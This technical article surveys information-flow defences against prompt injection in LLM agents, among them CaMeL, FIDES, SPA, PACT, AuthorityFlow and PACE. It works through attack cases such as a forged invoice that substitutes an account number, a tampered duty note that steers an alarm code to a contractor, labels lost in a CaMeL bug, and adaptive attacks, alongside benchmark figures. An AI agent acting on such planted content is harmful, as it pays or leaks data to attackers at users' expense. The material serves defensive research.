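Trying again does not help an attacker get past a fixed comparison of labels, because the comparison gives the same answer every time. By contrast, planted text succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

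### How labels combine

The simplest scheme has two levels, untrusted and trusted, with trusted ranked higher. When the agent makes a new value out of several others, the new value takes the lowest level among them. If $I(x)$ is the level of a value $x$, and the agent makes $z$ from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$I(z) = \min\big(I(x_1), \dots, I(x_n)\big)$$

Each tool $f$ has a minimum level $I_{\min}(f)$. The software runs a call only if every argument $\theta_k$ reaches that level:

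$$I(\theta_k) \ge I_{\min}(f) \quad \text{for every } k$$

These rules follow the integrity model that K. J. Biba published at the MITRE Corporation in 1977. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, a program that reads data below its own integrity level must drop to that level, and it may not write to anything above its level. An agent that reads the Acme invoice therefore drops to a lower level, where it may not authorise a transfer.

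Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, allows any number of integrity levels and does not require every pair to be ranked. For example, a company might have one level for values that its accounts staff entered and another for values that a supplier signed, with neither above the other. A value derived from both kinds gets the highest level that is below both levels.

Most of these systems also track secrecy, which follows the opposite rule, so a text made from a secret document and a public one is secret. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that lists who may read each document and allows a text made from two documents to go only to people on both lists. This gives the software another way to catch a substituted recipient. In the earlier example of sending Bob a document, the attacker's address would not be on the document's list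 of readers. Tracking secrecy does not help with the Acme invoice, because that attacker wants money, not information.

### The Acme invoice with its labels

Suppose the user's request names the invoice file, the bank's transfer tool requires trusted arguments, and the planner has written this plan without seeing the file:

```
1  file    = read_file("acme-invoice.pdf")
2  details = quarantined_model("find the amount and account", file)
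3  transfer(amount = details.amount, account = details.account)
```

The labels then develop as follows.

| Step | Value | Sources | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Pay the Acme invoice", with the file's name | The user | Trusted |
| Plan | The three lines above | The request | Trusted |
| Line 1, input | The file's name | The request | Trusted |
| Line 1, result | The text of the invoice | The file's name (trusted) and contents that a stranger may have written (untrusted) | Untrusted |
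| Line 2 | The amount and the account number | The text of the invoice | Untrusted |
| Line 3 | The two arguments of the transfer | Line 2 | Untrusted, so the software blocks the call |

In line 1, a trusted file name leads to an untrusted result. A tool may fetch outside data even when the user chose every argument, so SPA gives each tool a label for its output as well as a requirement for its input. In line 2, the quarantined model's answer inherits the label of the text it read. If the model could raise that label, an attacker could make the false account trusted by passing it through the model.

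The check stops the fraud but would block an honest payment too, because a genuine invoice would get the same labels.

If the request names Acme's real account, the account is trusted, but the amount still comes from the untrusted file. A single requirement for the whole tool blocks the call if any argument is untrusted, so the payment can go through only if the rules treat the account and the amount separately.

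### A trusted address that an untrusted note selects

An attacker can also influence a value without supplying it. Suppose a user asks an agent to email the office's new alarm code, 7730, to whoever is on duty this week. A note in a shared folder names the person on duty, and the addresses are in a contact list that only the user can edit. A contractor who is in the contact list but not on duty changes the note to name himself. The plan, with the label of each new value, might be:

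```
1  note     = read_file("duty-note")                      (untrusted)
2  name     = quarantined_model("who is on duty?", note)  (untrusted)
3  contacts = load_contacts()                             (trusted)
4  for each contact in contacts:
5      if contact.name equals name:
6          send_email(to = contact.address, body = "The new code is 7730")
```

An explicit flow copies data from one value into another, as when the invoice's account number ends up in the transfer. Software that tracks only explicit flows does not flag line 6. The address came from the contact list and the text from the user, so both arguments are trusted and the contractor gets the code.

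The note affected the email through line 5, where it decided which address the agent would use. This is an implicit flow. To track it, Girrens and Wang's system keeps one more label, $pc$, for the conditions under which the current step runs. When the plan enters a branch with condition $p$, this label becomes

$$pc' = \min\big(pc, I(p)\big)$$

and the level of a step $s$ that uses values $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

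$$I_{\text{eff}}(s) = \min\big(pc, I(x_1), \dots, I(x_n)\big)$$

In the example, $pc$ starts as trusted because the request came from the user. The loop in line 4 does not lower it, since the contact list is trusted. Line 5 compares a trusted name with an untrusted one, so the condition is untrusted and $pc'$ drops to untrusted. Line 6 therefore has an untrusted level, even though both its arguments are trusted. If sending email requires a trusted level, the software blocks the email.

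Whether copy tracking misses the attack depends on how the planner wrote the plan, which neither the attacker nor the user chooses. A different plan could give the note and the contact list to the quarantined model and ask for the right address. The answer would get the lower of the two inputs' integrity labels, so copy tracking would block the email.

Blocking the email has the same drawback as blocking the invoice payment, because an honest note would also lower $pc$. The danger is smaller here because an outsider cannot add an address to the contact list. At most, the note can make the agent send the code to the wrong contact. A designer could reasonably accept that risk for an ordinary email but not for an alarm code.

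### FIDES: a label for what the planner has read

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES for agents that choose each step after seeing the last result. Because these agents have no complete plan to inspect, FIDES gives the planner's context the lowest label of anything the planner has read. Before each tool call, it checks this label and the labels of the arguments.

A context label alone would make agents nearly useless, because a single untrusted email would lower the label for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing some results in variables outside the context, which work like the placeholders described earlier. Unlike Willison's Dual LLM design, FIDES hides a result only when it would lower the context's label, so the planner can still read trusted results directly.

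When the planner needs to learn something from a hidden result, it asks a quarantined model, and the software lets that model produce only text that fits a fixed format. FIDES also records the type of each answer, and its rules can use the type to decide whether to raise the answer's trust level. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer can choose between at most two values, whereas free text can contain anything.

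In the Acme case, the invoice stays in a variable, the context stays trusted, and FIDES blocks the transfer because the account argument is untrusted. In the alarm-code case, a planner that reads the note to find out who is on duty lowers the integrity label of its own context, and FIDES blocks the email. The context label therefore covers implicit flows that pass through the planner. Costa and colleagues' formal analysis of run-time label tracking concerns explicit flows. They consider guarantees about these flows enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

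The planner must read untrusted data to handle some requests. For example, if a user asks it to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, it cannot choose which tools to call until it reads the tasks.

With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the rule checks, every planner tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through, so hiding untrusted data from the planner was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. When no rules were in force, the mechanism for hiding and revealing data lowered utility by 6.3%. Like other AgentDojo results, these are weak evidence about attacks that supply false account numbers.

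### CaMeL: tags on the variables of a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL also keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later paper on planning under label rules. But CaMeL's planner writes its whole plan at the start, as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables each variable was derived from.

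Willison gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has a quarantined model extract the address, and passes the address to the email tool. Because the email is untrusted, the address is too, and the interpreter can ask the user to approve it before the tool sends the reminder.

The tags, called capabilities in CaMeL, record where a value came from and who may receive it. According to Girrens and Wang, rules written over such tags can express requirements that a ranking of levels cannot. For example, a rule for transfers could accept an account only from the bank's list of saved payees. But each tool then has its own hand-written rule, and a weak rule leaves its tool poorly protected.

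CaMeL has a normal mode, which tracks explicit flows, and a strict mode, which also tracks implicit ones. By those definitions, only normal mode would send the contractor the alarm code.

CaMeL's use of Python makes tracking harder. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using the system in companies, CaMeL's restricted version of Python still has loose data types, errors that redirect the program, and ways for a program to inspect itself. Errors can create implicit flows, because a badly formed value in an untrusted file can cause an error that determines which steps run. The paper recommends a smaller language designed for security. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated side channels in their own system, which leak information without any flow that the labels record.

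### SPA: checking the whole plan before it runs

Girrens and Wang took the smaller-language approach in SPA. A plan may contain only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored value, call a tool, query the quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. Arguments cannot contain calculations or text templates. These limits let a checker read every dependency directly from the plan.

The checker applies the rules above to the whole plan before any tool runs. Which way a branch will go is not yet determined, so the checker applies the condition's label to both sides. If one tool call fails the check, SPA rejects the plan and runs none of it. CaMeL and FIDES check during the run, so they may block a step after earlier ones have already had effects.

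SPA doesn't return the reason for a rejection to the planner. Otherwise, Girrens and Wang point out, the planner could keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passed. In messages to the user, SPA blanks out only the offending item and shows the rest.

SPA also keeps labels on stored values, such as an account number that the agent reads on Monday for a payment on Tuesday. It stores the value, its label and a description for the planner separately. The description gives the value's format, what it represents, why the agent fetched it and which request produced it.

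On Tuesday, the planner reads only the description and adds a retrieval step to its plan. The software retrieves the number with Monday's label attached, so the transfer fails the check as it would have on Monday. In an agent that keeps ordinary notes, the number would be part of its own memory on Tuesday, with no record that it came from a stranger's file.

Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. When an earlier request had stored the needed value, later plans retrieved it in 89.9% of cases, or 95.4% with label checks off. With label checks off, letting the planner see stored values directly raised utility only from 62.5% to 65.9%. The test provides less evidence about security because the attacks were AgentDojo's usual planted commands, which Girrens and Wang acknowledge are a weak test of a false value stored for later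 use.

### Lost and wrong labels

Label rules fail without warning when the label is wrong. For example, Choi and colleagues ran CaMeL against their 108 forged records. In normal mode, with its label rules on, CaMeL let through 23.1% of the attacks, only two attacks fewer than with the rules off.

Choi and colleagues traced this to the step where the quarantined model extracts a value from a tool's result. The software did not copy the untrusted label onto the extracted value, so the value passed the rules as if it were trusted. They called this an implementation bug and reported it to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% is therefore little evidence of how well explicit tracking works when the labels are preserved.

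Strict mode stopped all 108 forgeries, but the bug makes the comparison between the two modes unreliable, so it's unclear whether tracking implicit flows was the reason. Strict mode may have caught some attacks only because it recorded the same source by another route.

A label can also be wrong from the start. Almost every design treats what the user types as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues credit Willison with pointing out that this fails when someone tricks the user into pasting in outside text. The same failure occurs when a user copies the account number from a forged invoice. Narisetty and colleagues also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats a value as trusted if a developer forgot to label it. Treating unlabelled values as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until the developer noticed the missing label.

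| Case | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted value where the tool requires trust | The invoice's account number in a transfer | Blocked, whether false or genuine |
| Untrusted value where the rule allows it | The invoice's amount, if the rule covers only the account | Missed |
| Lost or wrong label | An account number that the user pasted from a forged invoice | Missed |
| Trusted value that untrusted data selected | The contractor's address, chosen by the duty note | Missed if the software tracks only copies, blocked if it tracks implicit flows |

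### Keeping the source when a model rewrites a value

The bug in CaMeL occurred at the step that is hardest for any label system to handle, where a model reads one text and writes another. Ideally, the software would measure how much each input influenced the output. Kim and colleagues observe that this is difficult and usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

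Like Kim and colleagues' system, SPA instead assumes that everything the model read influenced everything it wrote. The labels therefore never omit a source, but they stay useful only if each call to the model covers little text.

Another approach, used in *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to record every value the agent handles, along with its origin. Just before a tool runs, the software compares each argument with that record, and a match links the argument to its source. A second search looks for protected values such as passwords and recognises common ways of re-encoding them. Li and colleagues say that it still misses values that a model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. It would presumably also miss values changed by simple arithmetic, as in the team-dinner case.

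AuthorityFlow, a system by Wang, Ma and colleagues, uses a second model to trace which facts an argument depends on and which stretch of text supports each fact. This can follow a chain of reasoning that text matching would lose. Removing this tracing of intermediate facts lowered benign utility from 82.64% to 56.94% and raised attack success from 9.03% to 11.81%.

Tracing quality depends on the model. With Qwen3.6-27B as the tracing model, 9.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15.28% with GPT-4o and 24.31% with Llama-3.3-70B. The tracing model also has to read the attacker's text, so tracing loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

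An attacker who controls one agent could also drop or change a label before another agent uses the value, for example when one agent reads the Acme invoice and a second makes the payment. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) puts the labels in the layer of software through which all the agents call their tools. This layer signs each label with a key that no agent holds, so it can detect when an agent alters one. A dishonest agent could still present a genuine label that belongs to another, trusted value, so the layer also keeps its own record of where each value came from and relies on that record instead of on what the agent presents.

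In tests, all 24 instructions hidden in images succeeded against an undefended group of agents, and none succeeded against this design. Ordinary label tracking did equally well within one program but failed once a label passed through an agent the attacker controlled. The tests used planted instructions, but the same record would also track a false account number.

### What the checks stop and what they cost

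The table shows the measured effect of label checks on attacks and on ordinary work. CaMeL is compared with an agent that has no defence, and SPA with a version of itself that has the label checks switched off.

| Test and model | System | Attack success, without and with label checks | Benign utility, without and with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged records, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL, strict mode | 49.1% → 0% | 86.5% → 36.5% |
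| FactAuthBench, Qwen3.6-27B | CaMeL with its rules | 93.06% → 0.69% | 90.28% → 43.75% |
| FactAuthBench, GPT-4o | CaMeL with its rules | 57.64% → 2.08% | 81.94% → 39.58% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| AgentDojo split into several requests, GPT-5.4 nano | SPA | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |

FactAuthBench gives the best evidence on value substitution, because its attacks aim to put a false value into a call. CaMeL let through one attack of 144 with Qwen and three with GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent on Qwen completed 29.17% of users' tasks correctly with CaMeL and 3.47% without it. On GPT-4o, CaMeL made little difference, with 26.39% completed correctly with it and 27.78% without.

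The SPA results show much less about attacks because SPA's fixed plan alone stopped all but four of AgentDojo's 949 attacks, which all involved one banking task. The label checks stopped those four attacks but lowered utility by 24 percentage points. In the version with several requests, the remaining 0.2% attack success rate is about two runs, and Girrens and Wang report that AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

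Label checks reduce utility because many legitimate tasks need values from outside, such as paying a bill from a file, booking a hotel from a web search, or replying to an address in an email. Without label checks, about 81% of SPA's runs reached plan execution. With them, about 37% did, and the checker stopped about 53%, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang consider this loss inherent in strict rules and suggest ways to reduce it, such as labels for single fields, separate requirements for each argument, or endorsement, in which the system raises a value's trust level after an explicit check.

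CaMeL's designers reported a much smaller loss. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL agent, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% without the defence. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Strict mode probably explains part of the gap between this 77% and Choi and colleagues' 36.5%, and the rules they added to cover the agent's final answer may explain another part.

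A system can also ask the user instead of refusing, as CaMeL does in Willison's example. This lets some blocked tasks go ahead, but the user then has to judge whether an account number is correct, which the software could not do. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the system's limitations, and Willison adds that people who are constantly asked for approval start to say yes to everything.

### Tests against attackers who know the rules

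Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had tested these systems almost entirely against fixed sets of attacks written before the defences existed. Earlier defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text had also looked strong on such tests. But when Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of those defences with methods adapted to each one, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

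Label checks may not fail in the same way. A fixed comparison is harder to evade than a classifier, and the attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit. To substitute a value, the attacker needs an argument that accepts outside values or a place where the software loses the label. The account number in CaMeL's normal mode would have been a suitable target. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has shown that label systems can be broken in this way, but that no independent group has systematically tried.

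Their own experiment tests Progent, which checks calls against rules and does not use labels. On AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to target Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They call this a single small data point because they tried one attack template on one weak model.

Li and colleagues also ran a small adaptive search against PACE, trying to trigger 30 actions that the user had not authorised, and none succeeded. The version they tested can restore a call that part of the system would have blocked, or repair a call without checking it again, so their formal guarantee does not fully cover that version.

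## Setting trust separately for each argument

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The email tool takes two arguments, a recipient and a body. The body has to come from the page, because the user asked for a summary of it, but the page should not be able to supply the recipient. A single minimum level of trust for the whole tool cannot allow the first and prevent the second.

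Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) base a defence on this distinction in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*. They call an argument authority-bearing if it determines where the agent's power is directed or what operation the agent carries out, as recipients, web addresses, shell commands, file paths and passwords do. Content arguments, such as summaries and the bodies of reports, mainly carry text. They consider untrusted text harmless while the agent only reads it or passes it on as content, but dangerous when it sets an authority-bearing argument.

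### Why one verdict per call fails

Fan and colleagues prove the point with two email calls.

| | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest call | The user | The web page | Allow |
| Attack | The web page | The web page | Block |

Consider a monitor that blocks a sensitive tool whenever any argument falls below one minimum level. It looks only at the least trusted argument, and since the user ranks above the web page,

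$$\min(\text{user}, \text{web page}) = \text{web page} = \min(\text{web page}, \text{web page})$$

The monitor therefore blocks both calls or allows both, whatever minimum trust level it uses. Blocking them makes the honest task fail, and allowing them lets the attack succeed. A monitor with a separate minimum for each argument can require the user's trust level for the recipient and accept any source for the body, which allows the honest call and blocks the attack.

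Ordinary logs have the same gap, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do. A log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient, the subject or the body came from the page.

### PACT's contracts

PACT, a system by Fan and colleagues, runs outside the model and checks every tool call just before it executes. Each tool has a contract that assigns each argument one of six roles.

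| Role | Typical arguments | Default minimum trust |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipients, accounts, web addresses, file paths | The user |
| Command | Shell commands, database requests that change data | The user or higher, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Passwords, access tokens | The highest level |
| Content | Message bodies, summaries, quoted text | None |
| Selector | Identifiers, filters | Depends on the tool |
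| Control | Settings such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

Arguments with the same name can have different roles in different tools. A "query" is content in a web search, but in a database tool it can be a command that deletes records.

PACT ranks sources in four levels. The highest, "trusted", covers constants that the agent's own software generates. The user's words rank second, structured results from internal tools third, and external text such as web pages, emails and retrieved files last.

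Every value $v$ carries a tag with three parts:

$$\pi(v) = \langle O(v), \tau(v), B(v) \rangle$$

$O(v)$ is the set of sources that contributed to the value, $\tau(v)$ is its trust level, and $B(v)$ lists any checks that the value still has to pass. When the agent makes a value $z$ from two others, $x$ and $y$, PACT fills in the three parts of its tag as follows:

$$O(z) = O(x) \cup O(y), \qquad \tau(z) = \min\big(\tau(x), \tau(y)\big), \qquad B(z) = B(x) \cup B(y)$$

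The trust level follows the same rule as the integrity labels described earlier, but PACT also keeps all the sources and outstanding checks. An untrusted value can therefore still be traced to its source after it is mixed with trusted ones.

For argument $i$, the contract sets a minimum trust level $\tau_i^{\min}$, a set of forbidden sources $F_i$ and a set of required checks $R_i$. PACT allows the call only if every argument meets three conditions:

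$$\tau(v_i) \ge \tau_i^{\min}, \qquad O(v_i) \cap F_i = \emptyset, \qquad B(v_i) \cup R_i \subseteq \text{Discharged}$$

In words, the value is trusted enough, none of its sources is forbidden for this argument, and it has passed every required check. "Discharged" is the set of completed checks.

The list of forbidden sources covers a case that the minimum trust level can miss. An agent might pass text from a web page through an internal tool that reformats it, and the output might then get the higher trust level of a tool result. The tag still lists the web page as a source, so a contract that forbids web pages for that argument blocks the call. In a controlled test, removing this record of earlier steps cut the share of attacks stopped from 100% to 80% and did not increase the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

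### Contract levels and certificates

Writing a detailed contract for every tool takes work, so PACT also accepts less detailed ones. Fan and colleagues defined four levels of detail and measured how many legitimate tasks each allowed when all the tags were correct. Every level stopped all the attacks.

| Level | What PACT checks | Honest tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The whole call, at the highest trust level | 8.3% |
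| L1 | All arguments, against one minimum for that kind of tool | 58.3% |
| L2 | Each argument, against the minimum for its role | 100% |
| L3 | As L2, but a certificate can clear a failed check | 100% |

L0 would block even an email that the user had dictated in full, because the user's words rank below the highest trust level. Fan and colleagues prove that each contract level blocks only calls that the previous level also blocks. A vague contract therefore reduces the number of tasks the agent completes but does not weaken security, provided that the roles in the more detailed contract are correct.

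L3 adds endorsement, which can raise a value's trust. A procedure that the contract names can issue a certificate $d = (r, s, \rho, \tau^{\max})$, where $r$ is the failed check, $s$ is the procedure, $\rho$ is the set of roles in which the certificate is valid, and $\tau^{\max}$ is the highest trust it can give. The certified value $v^d$ gets a new tag:

$$\pi(v^d) = \langle O(v) \cup \{s\},\ \min(\tau^{\max}, \tau_{\text{cert}}(s)),\ B(v) \setminus \{r\} \rangle$$

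Here $\tau_{\text{cert}}(s)$ is the level that the procedure can grant. The value keeps its original sources, and the certificate clears only the check specified in it. If a procedure certifies a string as a payment target, the agent still cannot use it as a shell command, because the certificate does not cover that role.

### The Acme invoice under PACT

Suppose the user names the invoice file and asks the agent to pay the bill. Under PACT, the process would go as follows.

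1. The agent asks to read the file. The file's path is a target and came from the user, so PACT allows the call.
2. PACT tags everything in the file as external, with the invoice as its source.
3. The agent proposes a transfer, using the account and amount from the file.
4. PACT finds that the account is a target, which requires at least the user's trust level, but has only external trust.
5. PACT looks for a certificate that covers this failure. If there is none, it blocks the transfer.

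The amount is harder to classify. PACT's rules for assigning roles from argument names cover accounts but do not mention sums of money, and none of the six roles obviously fits. If the deployer treats the amount as content, an attacker can inflate it, but if the deployer requires the user's trust level for it, the agent can never take an amount from a bill. The table assumes that the amount is content.

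| Request and contract | Genuine invoice | Invoice with the attacker's account | Genuine account, inflated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay the Acme invoice", L2 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Pay the Acme invoice to account 4471", L2 | Paid | The money goes to Acme | Acme receives too much |
| "Pay the Acme invoice", L3, with certificates for saved payees | Paid if Acme is a saved payee | Blocked unless the attacker is a saved payee | Acme receives too much if it is a saved payee |

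PACT improves on a single minimum trust level for the whole tool mainly in the middle row, where the user has fixed the account and the agent can take the amount from the file without being blocked. For the original request, L2 does no better than the integrity labels described earlier, because it blocks the genuine invoice as well as the forged one.

### How well PACT worked

Fan and colleagues first tested the rule by itself, giving every system correct tags and contracts. The percentages they report for their 17 test cases imply 9 legitimate calls and 8 attacks.

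| System | Honest calls allowed, of 9 | Attacks blocked, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 | 0 |
| FIDES, simplified | 6 | 3 |
| CaMeL, simplified | 3 | 8 |
| PACT, L2 | 9 | 8 |

PACT's 100% for both utility and security shows that the rule works as intended, but the researchers built the cases around calls that mix trusted and untrusted arguments, which is what PACT separates. They also wrote the simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL. A somewhat stronger result is that PACT blocked 25 attacks that exploited knowledge of how it works, and correctly handled 30 that the researchers generated after finalizing the contracts.

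In the more realistic test, on AgentDojo, software wrote the contracts and determined the tags. It assigned roles based on the tools' names and descriptions. To tag a value, it looked for an exact match in the user's request or an earlier tool result, and used a language model for some of the unclear cases. If the source of an authority-bearing argument was unclear, it assumed low trust.

| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Attacks stopped with no defence, of 27 |
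|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 24 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 24 |
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 25 |

PACT and CaMeL both reached 100% security on the first three models, which Fan and colleagues call the strongest, and PACT's utility was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's. For Qwen-plus and Qwen-turbo, the paper's results table also gives PACT 100% security, but the text gives 96.3%, which means PACT missed one attack.

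The security figures are not very informative, because the undefended agents already resisted at least 24 of the 27 attacks, and AgentDojo's attacks plant commands instead of false values. The utility figures are more useful. Of the 97 ordinary tasks, separate rules for each argument recover 8 to 15 that CaMeL's stricter handling loses on those three models, though PACT still completes fewer than an undefended agent.

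Setting a separate minimum trust level for each argument is not enough without roles. When Fan and colleagues required the user's trust level for every argument, utility fell to 14.4%. When they accepted external data for every argument, utility rose to 18.6%, but security fell to 92.6%. With roles, PACT kept utility at 18.6% and reached 96.3% security, a difference of only one attack. Roles had a much larger effect on utility in their controlled test, where it fell from 100% to 40% without them.

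### Does CaMeL judge whole calls?

Fan and colleagues say that FIDES and CaMeL make decisions about whole tool calls, so they cannot let a web page fill the body of an email while requiring the recipient to come from the user. Girrens and Wang, however, say that CaMeL's policies can require a particular tool argument to come from a trusted source, as PACT does for recipients.

Girrens and Wang's reading seems better supported. Willison's account of CaMeL also includes a rule about the recipient's address alone. Fan and colleagues' simplified version of CaMeL lost six of nine honest calls, but that may be due more to the rules they gave it than to a limit of the design.

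CaMeL relies on a hand-written policy for each tool, whereas PACT derives most of its rules from the roles, so the deployer mainly has to check that each argument has the right role. In a seven-day trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls, but the trial was too small to show how often it would fail.

### AuthorityFlow: which source may settle which fact

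A PACT contract belongs to a tool and stays the same for every request. But whether the Acme invoice should be able to supply an account number depends on what the user asked for. The invoice is the right source if the user asks the agent to pay the bill using the details on it, but not if the user asks for a payment to a saved payee.

AuthorityFlow, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, therefore sets the rules separately for each request. It splits tool results into regions with a single origin, so the sender and body of an email become different regions. Each region gets a basic rating of high, low or unknown authority, and text cannot raise its own rating by claiming to be official. A language model then uses the request, the tool descriptions and these ratings to decide which region may settle which fact:

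$$A_T(r, f) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if region } r \text{ may settle fact } f \text{ for task } T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A review might be allowed to determine what a customer thought of a hotel but not where the hotel is. AuthorityFlow fixes these permissions before it examines any proposed argument, so neither the proposed value nor a later justification for it can change them.

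When the agent proposes a call, AuthorityFlow traces the evidence $E_i$ for each fact $f_i$ behind it, as described earlier. Its verdict on a fact has two parts:

$$V(f_i) = S(E_i, f_i) \wedge \text{Auth}(E_i, f_i)$$

$S$ is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, whoever wrote it. $\text{Auth}$ is 1 if every region that the evidence came from is allowed to settle that fact. The call goes ahead only if both values are 1 for every fact behind its important arguments. If a review clearly states a location, $S$ is 1, but AuthorityFlow still blocks the call because a review is not allowed to settle that fact.

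If an unrelated email claims that Acme has changed banks, AuthorityFlow should reject the new account number, because the user did not ask the agent to take payment details from that email. If the forged number is on the invoice, AuthorityFlow would probably accept it, since the user chose the invoice as the source. At L2, PACT blocks both the forged invoice and the genuine one.

On FactAuthBench, AuthorityFlow stopped most attacks at a small cost in ordinary work.

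| System | Agent model | Successful attacks, of 144 | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Qwen3.6-27B | 134 (93.06%) | 90.28% | 3.47% |
| CaMeL with its rules | Qwen3.6-27B | 1 (0.69%) | 43.75% | 29.17% |
| AuthorityFlow | Qwen3.6-27B | 13 (9.03%) | 82.64% | 27.08% |
| AuthorityFlow with purification | Qwen3.6-27B | 13 (9.03%) | 84.72% | 58.33% |
| No defence | GPT-4o | 83 (57.64%) | 81.94% | 27.78% |
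| CaMeL with its rules | GPT-4o | 3 (2.08%) | 39.58% | 26.39% |
| AuthorityFlow | GPT-4o | 8 (5.56%) | 73.61% | 20.83% |
| AuthorityFlow with purification | GPT-4o | 8 (5.56%) | 75.00% | 60.42% |

AuthorityFlow let through 12 more attacks than CaMeL on Qwen but completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the tool. For example, someone whose agent moves money might prefer CaMeL's rules.

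By itself, AuthorityFlow did not help users much during attacks, because blocking a bad call does not complete the task. An optional extra step, purification, uses the verdict to propose a corrected call, which must pass the same checks before it runs. Purification roughly doubled the share of tasks completed under attack on Qwen and nearly tripled it on GPT-4o, with no increase in successful attacks. It can work only if the agent has another source for the right value, such as a bank's payee record. If the invoice is the only source of Acme's account, purification cannot correct the call.

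To see what each part contributed, Wang, Ma and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Qwen.

| Part removed | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.03% | 82.64% |
| The test of whether the source may settle the fact | 62.50% | 86.81% |
| The test of whether the evidence supports the fact | 28.47% | 84.03% |
| Permissions that depend on the request | 7.64% | 59.72% |

Most of the protection came from checking the source. Checking that the source supports the value also mattered, perhaps because the verifier could otherwise accept a false value that cites an authorised source. Making the permissions depend on the request did not reduce attacks, but it preserved about 23 percentage points of utility. This supports the idea that a fixed rating for each source blocks too much legitimate work.

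The researchers got these results on their own benchmark and did not test attacks written to fool the model that does the checking. Such attacks could plausibly succeed more than 9% of the time.

### PACE and PROVISO

PACE, the system by Li and colleagues described earlier, adds each argument's recorded sources to an append-only graph of the agent's actions, then makes two checks before each call. It looks for a path by which untrusted or secret data could reach a harmful effect. It also works out what the call would do, such as which resource it would change, and compares this with what the user's request authorises. Nothing the model or an outsider writes can widen that authority.

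Li and colleagues tested the two checks separately on a subset of AgentDojo. Without a defence, 37.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8% of tasks. Either check alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 13.6% of tasks with the path check and 64.6% with the check on effects. The full system also stopped every attack and completed 67.2% of tasks. As with PACT, blocking every call that outside data has influenced stops attacks but prevents the agent from completing most tasks.

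PACE can check only what it records. Besides the reworded values mentioned earlier, it misses files that a tool reads without declaring them, further calls that a tool makes internally, and changes that someone makes to a document outside the monitored software. In the Acme payment, the request includes no account for the second check to compare with, so the outcome would depend on how the deployer's rules translate "pay the Acme invoice" into permissions.

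*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces written rules with a trained model. In its main example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a request for payment to account C. PROVISO stores the user's request and the deployer's rules as trusted text, and stores content the agent reads, such as the invoice, as external text. It also stores the agent's proposed action, a transfer to C, and an alternative, which could be a transfer to B or a refusal. It then estimates which action would have the better outcome and chooses that one.

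Yan and colleagues define an acceptable action much as Fan and colleagues do. Trusted text has to authorise the operation and its target, while the invoice may supply other details such as the amount. But Yan and colleagues train PROVISO to learn this rule from examples with known outcomes instead of programming it in. PROVISO also labels passages of text rather than individual arguments, so it does not record which line an account number came from.

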